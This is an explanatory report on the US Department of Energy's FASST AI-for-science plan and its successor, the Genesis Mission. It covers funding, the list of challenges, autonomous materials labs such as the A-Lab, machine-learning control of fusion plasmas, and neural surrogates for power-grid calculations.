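# Applying AI to US Department of Energy missions: the applications pillar of FASST and its continuation in the Genesis Mission

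## What did FASST propose to use AI for, and what became of the proposal?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a plan by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build large AI systems for scientific research, energy technology and national security. DOE announced the plan in May 2024 and published a roadmap in July, but Congress never passed the bill that would have established it. In November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme led by DOE with many of the same aims. DOE has since selected close to 300 projects under it.

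Besides energy research, DOE funds much of the country's basic physics, chemistry and materials science. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear weapons and works to keep others from obtaining nuclear material. Most of the research takes place at 17 national laboratories, such as Argonne near Chicago and Los Alamos in New Mexico, which run particle accelerators, X-ray and neutron sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. When the Department of Energy (2024) asked the public for advice on FASST, it counted over 40,000 scientists at DOE and its laboratories and called itself the leading generator of classified and unclassified scientific data. FASST was based on the premise that an organisation with this much data, computing power and staff could train AI for science that nobody else would.

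### The four pillars

Under the data pillar, DOE would convert its scientific data into a form that developers can use to train AI. Utility Dive reported from the July fact sheet that DOE would share the converted data with government, industry and scientific partners. The computing pillar called for a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers for AI. Under the models pillar, DOE would develop safe and trustworthy AI models, above all foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The applications pillar covered adapting these models for use in DOE's own work.

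The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) highlighted new battery materials, smart electricity grids and breakthroughs in fusion. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, had given a fuller account two months earlier in a slide presentation, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. He listed six kinds of task for the adapted models: autonomous experiments, scientific discovery, digital twins, inverse design, code optimisation and faster simulations. He expected hundreds or thousands of specific uses within these categories.

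Stevens also argued for public funding. He said that private AI efforts alone would not meet the scientific and security requirements of DOE's work, and that the federal government was investing too little in advanced AI outside commerce and defence. Carter, Feddema and colleagues had made the same point more mildly a year earlier in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, writing that the objectives and incentives of industry "only partially align with DOE's mission".

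The argument has held up unevenly. By mid-2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, judged industry to be ahead in developing AI models for science (*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). It also pointed to three start-ups (Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI) that had raised significant capital for automated materials laboratories, a field the national laboratories pioneered. It still saw a distinct role for government in basic science, classified research and national coordination problems such as the electricity grid. Those are all DOE missions, but they cover a narrower range of work than FASST claimed.

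### Where the targets came from

The ideas behind the applications pillar predate FASST. In 2019 DOE's laboratories held workshops on AI and sorted the results into 16 areas of application. They held a second series in 2022, organised around six methods that could serve many areas. Well over a thousand researchers took part across the two series. Carter and colleagues, who wrote up the second series in 2023, treated the methods as building blocks for work ranging from basic physics to weapons.

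One of the six is the surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Suppose a simulation code *f* takes an input *x*, such as the shape of a reactor part, and needs a day on a supercomputer to compute *f(x)*. Researchers run the code on a limited set of inputs, then adjust a neural network *g* until *g(x)* is close to *f(x)* on all of them. For the next input, they evaluate *g* instead, which may take a fraction of a second. Stevens wrote of simulations running 1,000 times faster and gave climate ensembles, in which scientists run a climate model many times with varied conditions, as one use. Nothing guarantees that *g* stays close to *f* for inputs unlike those it was trained on, so researchers have to keep checking it against the full code.

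In inverse design, a scientist specifies the properties they want and a program searches for a material or device that has them. This reverses the usual calculation, which starts with a material and works out its properties. The search can require a huge number of evaluations, which is one reason surrogate models matter so much to it. Stevens matched this method to energy storage, proteins, polymers and the modernisation of the nuclear stockpile.

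A candidate that looks good on a computer still has to be made in the real world. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. FASST's planners wanted to connect these laboratories to foundation models in a loop. Stevens expected the models to generate hypotheses and write experimental protocols for the robots, whose measurements would then be fed back to the models. Materials, chemistry and biology were the obvious places to start, along with the X-ray and neutron facilities, where experimenters compete for limited time.

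The workshops proposed using AI to predict and control the behavior of large machines and networks. The main tool for this is the digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine or system that is kept up to date with measurements from it. Operators can test a change on the twin before trying it on the real system. Stevens's examples included accelerators, buildings, reactors and the power grid. The last two of the six methods were AI for programming, including translating old scientific codes, and foundation models for scientific knowledge, which would draw on the literature to form hypotheses.

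After describing the methods, Stevens listed eleven foundation models, each matched to a part of DOE's mission. For instance, a materials and chemistry model would cover molecular dynamics, inverse design and self-driving laboratories, and engineers could fine-tune it for a particular manufacturing process. A "knowledge integration" model would handle communication with users and exchanges among the other ten models.

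Under Stevens's timetable, DOE would have three foundation models and 10 working applications in fiscal year 2026, rising to 12 models and 60 applications in 2030. The data effort aimed for 1,000 trillion tokens (the small units into which developers cut text and other data) within about five years, compared with the roughly 15 trillion he gave for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He estimated that the work would need about 2,000 extra full-time posts. These were planning figures for a programme that had no budget yet. Even if DOE had met the target, 60 applications would have been far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of uses advertised in the plan.

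### The request for information and the bill

DOE had not settled on its applications when it published the roadmap. In September 2024 its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies issued a request for information in the Federal Register (89 FR 74268), with questions on each pillar. On applications, it asked which areas of science, applied energy and national security were ready for AI breakthroughs, and how DOE could work with industry, universities and other agencies to ensure that foundation models led to breakthrough applications. The second question is harder, because a good general model does not by itself produce practical results such as a better battery.

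Answers and commentary varied in how much they supported FASST. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software, publishing and data companies, called itself an avid supporter and had endorsed the FASST bill early. Glenn Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, treated the initiative as a test of whether DOE could adjust to its changed position in computing, and expected the usual supercomputing companies to respond. In separate notes on the four pillars, Lockwood wrote "whatever that means" after the term "AI-ready".

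FASST's funding depended on Congress. At the launch, Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) reported a budget request of $455 million and the view that the work would need far more. On July 10, 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, the bill provided for $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total.

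The original text followed FASST closely. It gave the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up a programme whose components were FASST's four pillars under slightly longer names. The fourth was the "tuning and adaptation" of AI models for pressing scientific, energy and security applications. The laboratories would also have competed to host at least eight AI research centres, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. The programme's strategic plan had to be consistent with the 2023 workshop report.

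Manchin's committee approved a rewritten version of the bill and sent it to the full Senate on November 21, 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists its placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Even if the bill had passed, Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately, because a law of this kind only authorises spending.

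### From executive order to funded projects

The Genesis Mission began with an executive order instead of a bill. Trump signed Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on November 24, 2025, and compared the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order requires DOE to build a single platform that combines supercomputers, scientific datasets, field-specific foundation models, AI agents and tools for automating experiments. It gives the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges for the platform, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one of them. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and this one applies "subject to the availability of appropriations".

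Within weeks, DOE committed the first funds, more than $320 million for four initiatives, in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), dated December 10. The American Science Cloud will host data and models, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium will build models for science and engineering. The rest went to 14 projects in robotics and automation and 37 smaller awards for datasets and models. DOE also set a goal for the whole mission, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but gave no baseline. The executive order requires a yearly report on results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but doesn't specify how to combine them into a single measure of progress toward that goal.

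The list of challenges followed on February 12, 2026, according to Granted AI (2026), a grant-writing company. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes 26 challenges, giving for each a problem, an AI solution, a reason for DOE to do the work and an expected national benefit. Eight of the 26 belong to NNSA.

In March the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) opened a competition for projects, inviting teams from laboratories, universities and companies to apply for two sizes of award. Phase I offered $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, enough to try out an idea, and Phase II offered $6 million to $15 million over three years. On July 22 the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) announced 278 selections.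 Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest was a nuclear energy project called Prometheus, which Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) identified as a Phase II award led by Idaho National Laboratory. Its $60 million is four times the upper limit in the March call. Selection only opened negotiations, and DOE kept the right to withdraw.

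On the same day, the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026), and the Department of Energy (2026) reported over $800 million in promised support from outside partners. Neither total is directly comparable with the $293 million, which was funding for researchers to compete for.

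On October 8, 2026, the Department of Energy announced 12 more Phase II awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six more in Phase I (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Their subjects include fusion, geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth separation, enzyme design and the operation of particle accelerators. DOE put the first-year total at 297 projects. By then it had also begun to write "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of "AI". DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* explains the term as machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This would serve as an ordinary definition of AI and does not imply any ability beyond the human.

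### What carried over

Stevens listed models and DOE later listed problems, so the items do not match one to one, but their subjects are close enough to compare.

| Stevens's models, 2024 | Department of Energy challenges, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and chemistry | Materials with predictable functionality; autonomous laboratories | Kept, now two entries |
| Smart grid and infrastructure | Scaling the grid | Kept, with new stress on demand from data centres |
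| High-energy and particle physics | Physics "from quarks to the cosmos"; particle accelerators | Kept, now two entries |
| Advanced manufacturing | Advanced manufacturing | Kept |
| Biological systems | Biotechnology | Renamed, with more stress on industry |
| Nuclear security, including reactors | Nuclear energy; eight NNSA challenges | Kept and greatly enlarged |
| Computational intelligence | Quantum algorithms | Narrowed |
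| Environmental sciences, including climate | Water for energy | Recast |
| Knowledge integration | No challenge of its own | Partly moved to the platform's AI agents |
| Clean energy systems (solar, wind, hydrogen, storage) | No challenge of its own | Dropped, though batteries appear under materials |
| Carbon management | None | Dropped |
| No model of their own | Critical minerals, data centres, microelectronics, quantum systems, nuclear cleanup, buildings, subsurface energy | Added |

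Fusion is missing from the table because Stevens gave it no separate model, but it was one of the three uses that DOE advertised in July 2024, and it has its own challenge in 2026. The subjects that were dropped were closely tied to the Biden administration's climate policy, while several of the new ones, such as minerals and data centres, reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The physical sciences and nuclear work remained almost intact after the change of government.

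DOE has not presented any of this as a continuation of FASST. The executive order, the list of challenges and the funding announcements of December 2025 and of March and July 2026 do not mention FASST. The old FASST web address now redirects to the page on Super Intelligence, which does not mention it either. Outside observers do discuss the two together. Lockwood has noted that Genesis replaced FASST, while the Institute for Progress treats them as separate efforts by two administrations and writes that FASST "never got beyond the planning stage".

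Genesis continues FASST's work at the laboratories, but under different leadership. The platform in the executive order combines data, computing, models and applications, which were FASST's four pillars. Argonne, where Stevens works, leads the models consortium with $30 million, according to Granted AI. DOE wanted FASST to produce the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) similarly describes Genesis as the "world's most powerful integrated science discovery platform". FASST came out of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, whereas Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs Genesis.

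### Objections to the new programme

According to the Institute for Progress, the overlap exists because the 26 challenges come largely from research already under way at the national laboratories. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, builds on digital twins at Idaho National Laboratory, and the grid challenge on modelling at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The teams therefore have data and working tools from the first day, but the programme is hard to judge. If a reactor model that Idaho was already developing turns out well, Genesis may have sped it up or may only have renamed it. Gil has presented this reliance on existing research as a strength, and in October 2026 spoke of building "on extraordinary work already underway".

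The institute's main complaint was that Genesis lacked focus. It observed that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26, as well as a general platform for science that might need a different design. The March call made the goals less clear by listing 21 priority areas that only partly overlap with the 26 challenges. The institute wanted DOE to choose a few priorities and set a measurable outcome for each.

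DOE's list supports much of this. For nuclear energy, the department promises schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower, and it gives figures for the grid too. But for buildings it promises only lower costs and shorter timelines, and for critical minerals only less reliance on adversarial nations. Neither of these aims has a number attached, so almost any improvement would meet them.

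There is also a dispute over whether Genesis takes money from other research. According to the institute, most of the early funding came from DOE's regular appropriations, including the Office of Science budget of around $8 billion a year, or from funds that the laboratories direct to research of their own choosing. The 2025 tax and spending law provided a smaller amount of clearly new money, with $150 million for civilian AI work and $115 million for NNSA. When the base budget does not grow, money for Genesis comes at the expense of other projects, unless it funds AI work that would have been done anyway. DOE's award announcements give totals without showing which budget lines paid for them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much money was taken from other research and how much went to existing work relabelled as Genesis.

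The institute urged DOE to keep funding small, early-stage ideas from the laboratories and universities, but warned that some fields still lack the data or instruments for AI to help much. It also asked Congress to add money once DOE had set clear goals and a spending plan. The White House had requested $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis. When the institute wrote in mid-2026, the House had signalled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate had not decided.

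## Can AI speed up the discovery of materials and the development of fusion power?

Battery materials and fusion power were two of the three uses that DOE highlighted in the FASST roadmap, and both remain in Genesis. AI has made particular steps in each field much faster. Robots at a DOE laboratory have made dozens of compounds from recipes that software chose, and controllers trained with machine learning have steered the plasma in working fusion experiments. Slower steps, such as testing and construction, will largely determine whether these gains bring a better battery or a fusion power plant sooner.

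### How the discovery loop works

A search for a new material begins with candidate crystal structures or molecules, which come from either a generative model or a database of earlier calculations. A surrogate model estimates the candidates' properties to screen out most of them. Researchers check the best of the rest with a slower simulation, usually density functional theory (DFT), which computes a material's energy by approximating how its electrons behave. A robot then tries to make the predicted material, instruments measure the product, and the measurements go back to the models before the next round.

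For a crystal, the DFT check mostly tests stability. Let *E* be the candidate's energy per atom, and *E*mix the lowest energy per atom of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. The decomposition energy is *E* − *E*mix. If it is negative, the candidate is stable at absolute zero. If it is slightly positive, the candidate is metastable, like diamond, and may still be possible to make.

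The Department of Energy wrote in its list of Genesis challenges that building AI into every stage from discovery to product could cut time to market from many years or decades to months or a few years. It named batteries among the technologies that would benefit, but gave no baseline or deadline. Time to market also includes qualification tests and factory production, which are outside the loop. In a separate entry on manufacturing, DOE calls the gap between a discovery and a viable product the field's biggest challenge.

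### The A-Lab and its critics

The best-known trial of the loop took place at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California. In 2023 its creators reported in Nature that it had made 41 "novel compounds" from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. After criticism they corrected the paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and its title now ends in "inorganic materials".

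The targets came from the Materials Project, a Berkeley Lab database. According to the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*, it holds DFT calculations for more than 100,000 solids, and finding a way to make any one of them takes significant trial and error. The A-Lab was meant to automate that trial and error. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure. The researchers chose compounds that DFT placed within 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom of stability and that should survive in open air. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with similar known materials, and a second model chose the temperature. Robotic arms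 mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.

Machine-learning models then identified the crystals in the powder from how it scattered X-rays. If the target made up half of the product or less, an active-learning algorithm used the results so far to choose another recipe. For one calcium iron phosphate, the early recipes stalled at intermediate compounds from which the last reaction would release only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and skipped recipes whose outcomes it could infer from them, which could shrink the search by up to 80%.

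Chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the lab's automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also pointed out that the computed database assigns each element to fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. A compound that looks new in the database may therefore be an ordered version of a known disordered material.

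In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues on the A-Lab team largely conceded the criticism about novelty, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes from 57 targets. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. Outside reviewers examined the new analysis. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so it is a much stronger response to the charge of misidentification than to the charge that the materials were already known.

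Even with the lower count, the A-Lab made 63% of its targets. But only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried succeeded, and many of the successful samples contained prominent by-products. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and active learning produced the other six. Slow reactions were the main obstacle for 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab clearly failed to make. The researchers made two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, using standard techniques that the robots could not perform. They found no clear relationship between a target's decomposition energy and whether the A-Lab managed to make it. So more precise stability calculations might not help much in predicting which compounds a laboratory can make when those compounds are close to stable.

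The A-Lab made 36 of the compounds that DFT had predicted, several grams at a time. That is enough material to test in a device, but the experiment ended once the compounds were identified, and none was put to use.

### Molecules and rare earths

The main recent DOE laboratory product for molecules is Open Molecules 2025, a dataset that Berkeley Lab and Meta released in May 2025. It contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecular systems of up to 350 atoms. Developers use it to train surrogates that estimate energies and forces in a tiny fraction of the computing time DFT needs, so they can simulate larger systems for longer. These results are still predictions, and a surrogate trained only on DFT will reproduce DFT's mistakes. In the A-Lab's work, for example, DFT calculations wrongly showed a lanthanum manganese oxide to be highly unstable, although chemists have made it many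 times. This error probably made one of the A-Lab's targets look more stable than it was.

Rare-earth elements are chemically similar, so refiners have to repeat the same step many times to separate them. In October 2026 the Department of Energy chose to fund AXIS, a project led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which will use AI to design better electrochemical methods of extracting these elements from domestic sources. AXIS focuses on redox-active ligands, molecules that bind metal ions and change when they gain or lose electrons. An electrode could make the right ligand bind one metal and then release it. UW–Madison (2026) won five Genesis projects in July on subjects that also include critical minerals. These are research plans, and they have not yet produced an improved separation process.

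### Controlling a fusion plasma

Most designs for fusion power plants would join the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. This requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, at more than 100 million degrees. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from its walls. Higher pressure produces more fusion but also brings the plasma closer to instability. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that some instabilities grow within milliseconds. Physics codes are far too slow for a control system that has to act that quickly. For example, one kind of radio-wave heating takes minutes to simulate, according to Berkeley Lab.

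Tearing instability is especially dangerous because the nested magnetic surfaces that contain the plasma break and let heat escape. The plasma may then collapse, which is called a disruption. A few disruptions could permanently damage the inside of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. Operators can try to suppress a tear after it forms, but under the conditions planned for ITER, the plasma often collapses before they succeed. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a controller to keep the tear from forming.

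They tested it on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest magnetic fusion device in the United States. The team already had a neural network that predicted the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", a score for how likely it was to tear. They used this network as a simulator in which a second network could learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For each action, the controller received the reward

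*R* = *β* if *T* < *k*, and *R* = *k* − *T* otherwise,

where *β* is the normalised plasma pressure and *T* the tearability, both predicted for 25 milliseconds after the action, and *k* is a limit set by the researchers. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the pressure is 2. At a tearability of 0.4 the reward is 2, but at 0.6 it drops to −0.1. The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure only as long as the predicted tearability stayed under the limit. During an experiment it could change two things, the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and one aspect of the plasma's shape.

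In a comparison run under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, a tear appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma collapsed half a second later. With *k* set to 0.5, the learned controller kept the plasma stable until the planned end of the run. Its total performance over the run was also higher than that of a cautious conventional run at a pressure of 1.7. With *k* set to 0.7, the run also reached its planned end, but with a higher risk of tearing.

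The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. The network predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption and the controller commanded lower beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for other reasons. The controller's training had not included this limit. Seo and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept, and they tested each setting in one run.

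Later work has made such controllers easier to use. Most had been one-off demonstrations, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025). The paper introduced PACMAN, a shared system for running them. PACMAN checks the sensor data, passes it to the learned models, and turns their output into commands for the heating, gas and magnet systems, typically every 5 to 50 milliseconds. If an essential sensor fails, the controllers that need it do not run. Researchers have used PACMAN in five kinds of experiment on DIII-D, including further work on tearing. The networks it runs are tiny compared with the foundation models in the FASST plan. One of its main ways of running a network limits the network's file to about 3 megabytes.

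Surrogates are also used in live control. *TorbeamNN* (Rothstein, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to replace a code that calculates where microwaves heat the plasma. The network was more than 100 times faster than the simplified code already available for real-time use. On KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, it kept the heating on a moving target with an average error of 0.5 centimetres. Another program, Diag2Diag, generates sensor data to fill gaps in the measurements. Princeton University reported that the generated data agree with real data and are more detailed than a physical sensor could provide, which might allow future plants to use fewer instruments.

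Learned controllers sometimes only match conventional ones in accuracy. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compared the two over seven runs on EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. The learned controller held the plasma's height to within about 1 to 5 millimetres, roughly as well as the standard controller, but with less effort from the magnetic coils.

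### Predicting heat inside SPARC

SPARC is a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building in Devens, Massachusetts. Its inner surfaces will face intense heat, and some parts will shield others from it, leaving them in shadow. Engineers calculate these shadows with a code called HEAT, because a mistake could lead to a melted component. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), a DOE laboratory, worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company to train a neural network to calculate the shadows.

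In September 2024 PPPL reported that a full HEAT run took 90 seconds with the network, down from 45 minutes. The network itself took milliseconds, and most of the remaining time went on reading and writing files. Agreement with the original code was good overall, with an *R*² of 0.955 (1 would be a perfect match), but *R*² fell below 0.75 in eight of 186 cases. Corona, Churchill and colleagues show one case with an *R*² of 0.9992 and a typical error of 0.45 megawatts per square metre in *Generalizing Shadow Mask Predictions for SPARC Plasma-Facing Components Using Machine Learning*. They note that the network works only for the components and shapes in its training data. The journal article on the method, *Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components using HEAT code* (2025), gives real-time control as the ultimate goal.

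All these figures measure how closely the network matches HEAT, not how well it predicts heat in SPARC itself, because the machine was unfinished when the researchers did this work. Errors at high heat fluxes matter most to a designer trying to protect a wall. A different surrogate, in *Neural operator surrogate models of plasma edge simulations* (2025), did well at low fluxes but consistently underestimated high ones, and its errors grew as the flux rose.

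### The Genesis fusion platform and the SPARC twin

Genesis would combine tools like these in an AI-Fusion Digital Convergence Platform, which the Department of Energy (DOE) says will include physics codes, surrogates, foundation models for plasmas and materials, and digital twins of whole facilities. A designer could then see how a change in the plasma would affect the walls and the rest of the plant, instead of studying each part separately. The department expects the platform to shorten development and help with real-time control. DOE sets no target for speed, cost or date, although it set targets for nuclear fission and the grid.

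One of the first large projects in this area is a digital twin of SPARC, meant to simulate the machine and optimise its operation. The Department of Energy selected the project, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in October 2026. The company had already started by January, when Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) reported that it was building a twin with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the engineering group Siemens, so that staff could test ideas in simulation and quickly compare the results with experiments. Those comparisons will be possible only once SPARC is running. Berkeley Lab has a related Genesis project on twins of the superconducting magnets that compact fusion plants will need.

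### What faster prediction leaves undone

Critics of AI-driven discovery often argue that calculation was never the slowest step, and simple arithmetic supports them. If calculation takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a material takes ten years to develop, including two years of calculation. Even if AI makes the calculation 1,000 times faster, the project still takes about eight years. To reach DOE's goal of months to a few years, the laboratories would also have to speed up synthesis, testing and production.

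Autonomous laboratories are meant to shorten synthesis. The A-Lab ran continuously, trying about 21 recipes a day and using the results of failed ones to decide which others to skip. Qualifying a material for use is harder to shorten, because some kinds of damage appear only with time. In a fusion plant, years of neutron bombardment will knock atoms in the walls out of place. A model can help choose which alloys to test, but researchers still have to irradiate them and measure the result.

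The supply of tritium, a fusion fuel, is another physical constraint. Tritium is very scarce in nature and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so a fusion plant will have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. AI can compare blanket designs, but it cannot show that one will produce enough tritium. DOE partly accounts for this by planning for the platform to draw on tritium and blanket test stands, irradiation facilities and equipment that exposes materials to intense heat. Progress will depend on how quickly those facilities can produce results.

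The objection is much weaker for plasma control. A prediction is useless there if it arrives after the instability, so a surrogate that runs in milliseconds lets operators act on predictions in time, which they could not do before. Better control could also prevent disruptions that would shut down an expensive machine for repairs.

The twin cannot do much to speed up SPARC's construction at this stage. In August 2026, two months before the DOE award, the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The twin is more likely to help after the machine is switched on and the company tries to get more energy from the plasma than it puts in to heat it. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's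 behalf that SPARC would succeed. Even if it does, a commercial plant will need further design and construction, and the experts in Trabish's report disagreed about how long that would take.

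## What can AI do for the power grid, nuclear plants, and climate and water prediction?

Among these missions, AI has produced its clearest results on the power grid. Neural networks can solve the basic equations of a large transmission network about 30 times faster than a standard solver, but their errors grow when the network changes in ways their training data did not cover. For nuclear plants, DOE has set targets and chosen a large project, which has not yet reported results. In climate science, learned emulators can reproduce present conditions with little computation, but DOE has shifted its focus from how the climate will change to how much water will be available for producing energy.

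### The calculations behind a grid study

Engineers model an electricity network as a set of buses (the points where lines, generators and customers meet) and the lines that join them. They need to know how much power each line will carry, because an overloaded line heats up and may sag or disconnect. To find out, they solve the power-flow equations. The active power *P*ᵢ, the part that does useful work, entering the network at bus *i* is

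*P*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ Σₖ *V*ₖ (*G*ᵢₖ cos *θ*ᵢₖ + *B*ᵢₖ sin *θ*ᵢₖ)

where *V* is the size of the voltage at a bus, *θ*ᵢₖ is the difference in phase angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) between buses *i* and *k*, and *G* and *B* describe the lines. A second set of equations covers reactive power, which does no net work but helps to hold voltages up.

Because no formula gives the answer directly, engineers usually use the Newton–Raphson method, which starts from a guess, calculates how far the power at each bus is from balancing, corrects the voltages and angles, and repeats until the imbalance is close to zero. When that takes too long, they use the DC approximation, which assumes all voltages are normal and ignores losses. The flow on a line then depends only on the line's properties and the difference in angle between its ends. This is much faster, but it doesn't calculate voltages or reactive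 power.

One solution is not enough, because equipment can fail. Suppose two identical lines each carry 60 megawatts and can safely carry 100. If one fails, the other has to carry 120. Operators therefore test many possible failures, called contingencies. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 states and Manitoba, tests about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes.

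Before a new power plant or data centre can connect to the grid, engineers have to add it to a model of the network, repeat the contingency tests, and work out which lines or transformers need upgrading. For power plants at MISO, three rounds of study should take about 100, 105 and 60 days, followed by 108 days to negotiate an agreement. In *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, Westphal (2025) told an industry meeting on MISO's behalf that a cycle takes three to four years in practice. Only about 20% of projects reach an agreement, and when one drops out late, the engineers have to restudy the others.

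### How a surrogate shortens them

A surrogate trained on solved cases predicts a network's voltages and angles from its layout, loads and generation, without repeated guessing and correcting. GENCO, which IBM Research developed with partners including Brookhaven and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, adds layers that correct its predictions using the physical equations.

GENCO's speed advantage depends heavily on the size of the network. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) compared the model with a conventional Newton–Raphson solver, running GENCO on a high-end graphics chip and the solver on an 84-core processor. On networks of up to 500 buses, GENCO was at best about twice as fast, and on the smallest it was slower. At 2,000 and 10,000 buses, it was 28 and 29 times faster. For optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest safe generator settings, it was up to 81 times faster,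 on a 2,000-bus network. These timings exclude training, and the researchers trained a separate model for each network and task.

GENCO's average errors are small enough to be useful. The researchers tested it on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with ten components out of service, although it was trained on no more than two outages at a time. The power imbalance was below 1% at 84% of the buses, compared with 69% for the DC approximation. On lines overloaded by up to 10%, its load estimates were off by an average of 0.4% of the line's limit. The researchers also tested GENCO on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network.

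An operator needs to know about the worst cases as well as the average, and the results for the worst cases are much weaker. On a standard 118-bus benchmark, GENCO's average imbalance was under 1% of the average power at a bus, but its largest errors were often several times that average. All the rival networks that Puech and colleagues tested had the same problem.

Accurate voltage predictions can still violate the laws of physics. On a line where each degree of angle difference carries 100 megawatts, a surrogate model that overestimates the angle by half a degree at both ends still predicts the right flow, but one that is half a degree too high at one end and half a degree too low at the other gets the flow wrong by 100 megawatts. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (Kim, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four models on a 2,224-bus network of Great Britain.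 Before any correction, three of the four left larger power imbalances than a baseline that gave every bus its average voltage and angle.

Combining the two methods remedies this. A model built with GENCO's released software left an average imbalance of about 9 megavolt-amperes, a unit that covers both active and reactive power. Kim and colleagues halved the imbalance by removing error patterns that do not resemble real solutions. A single Newton–Raphson step then reduced it to below 0.1 megavolt-amperes.

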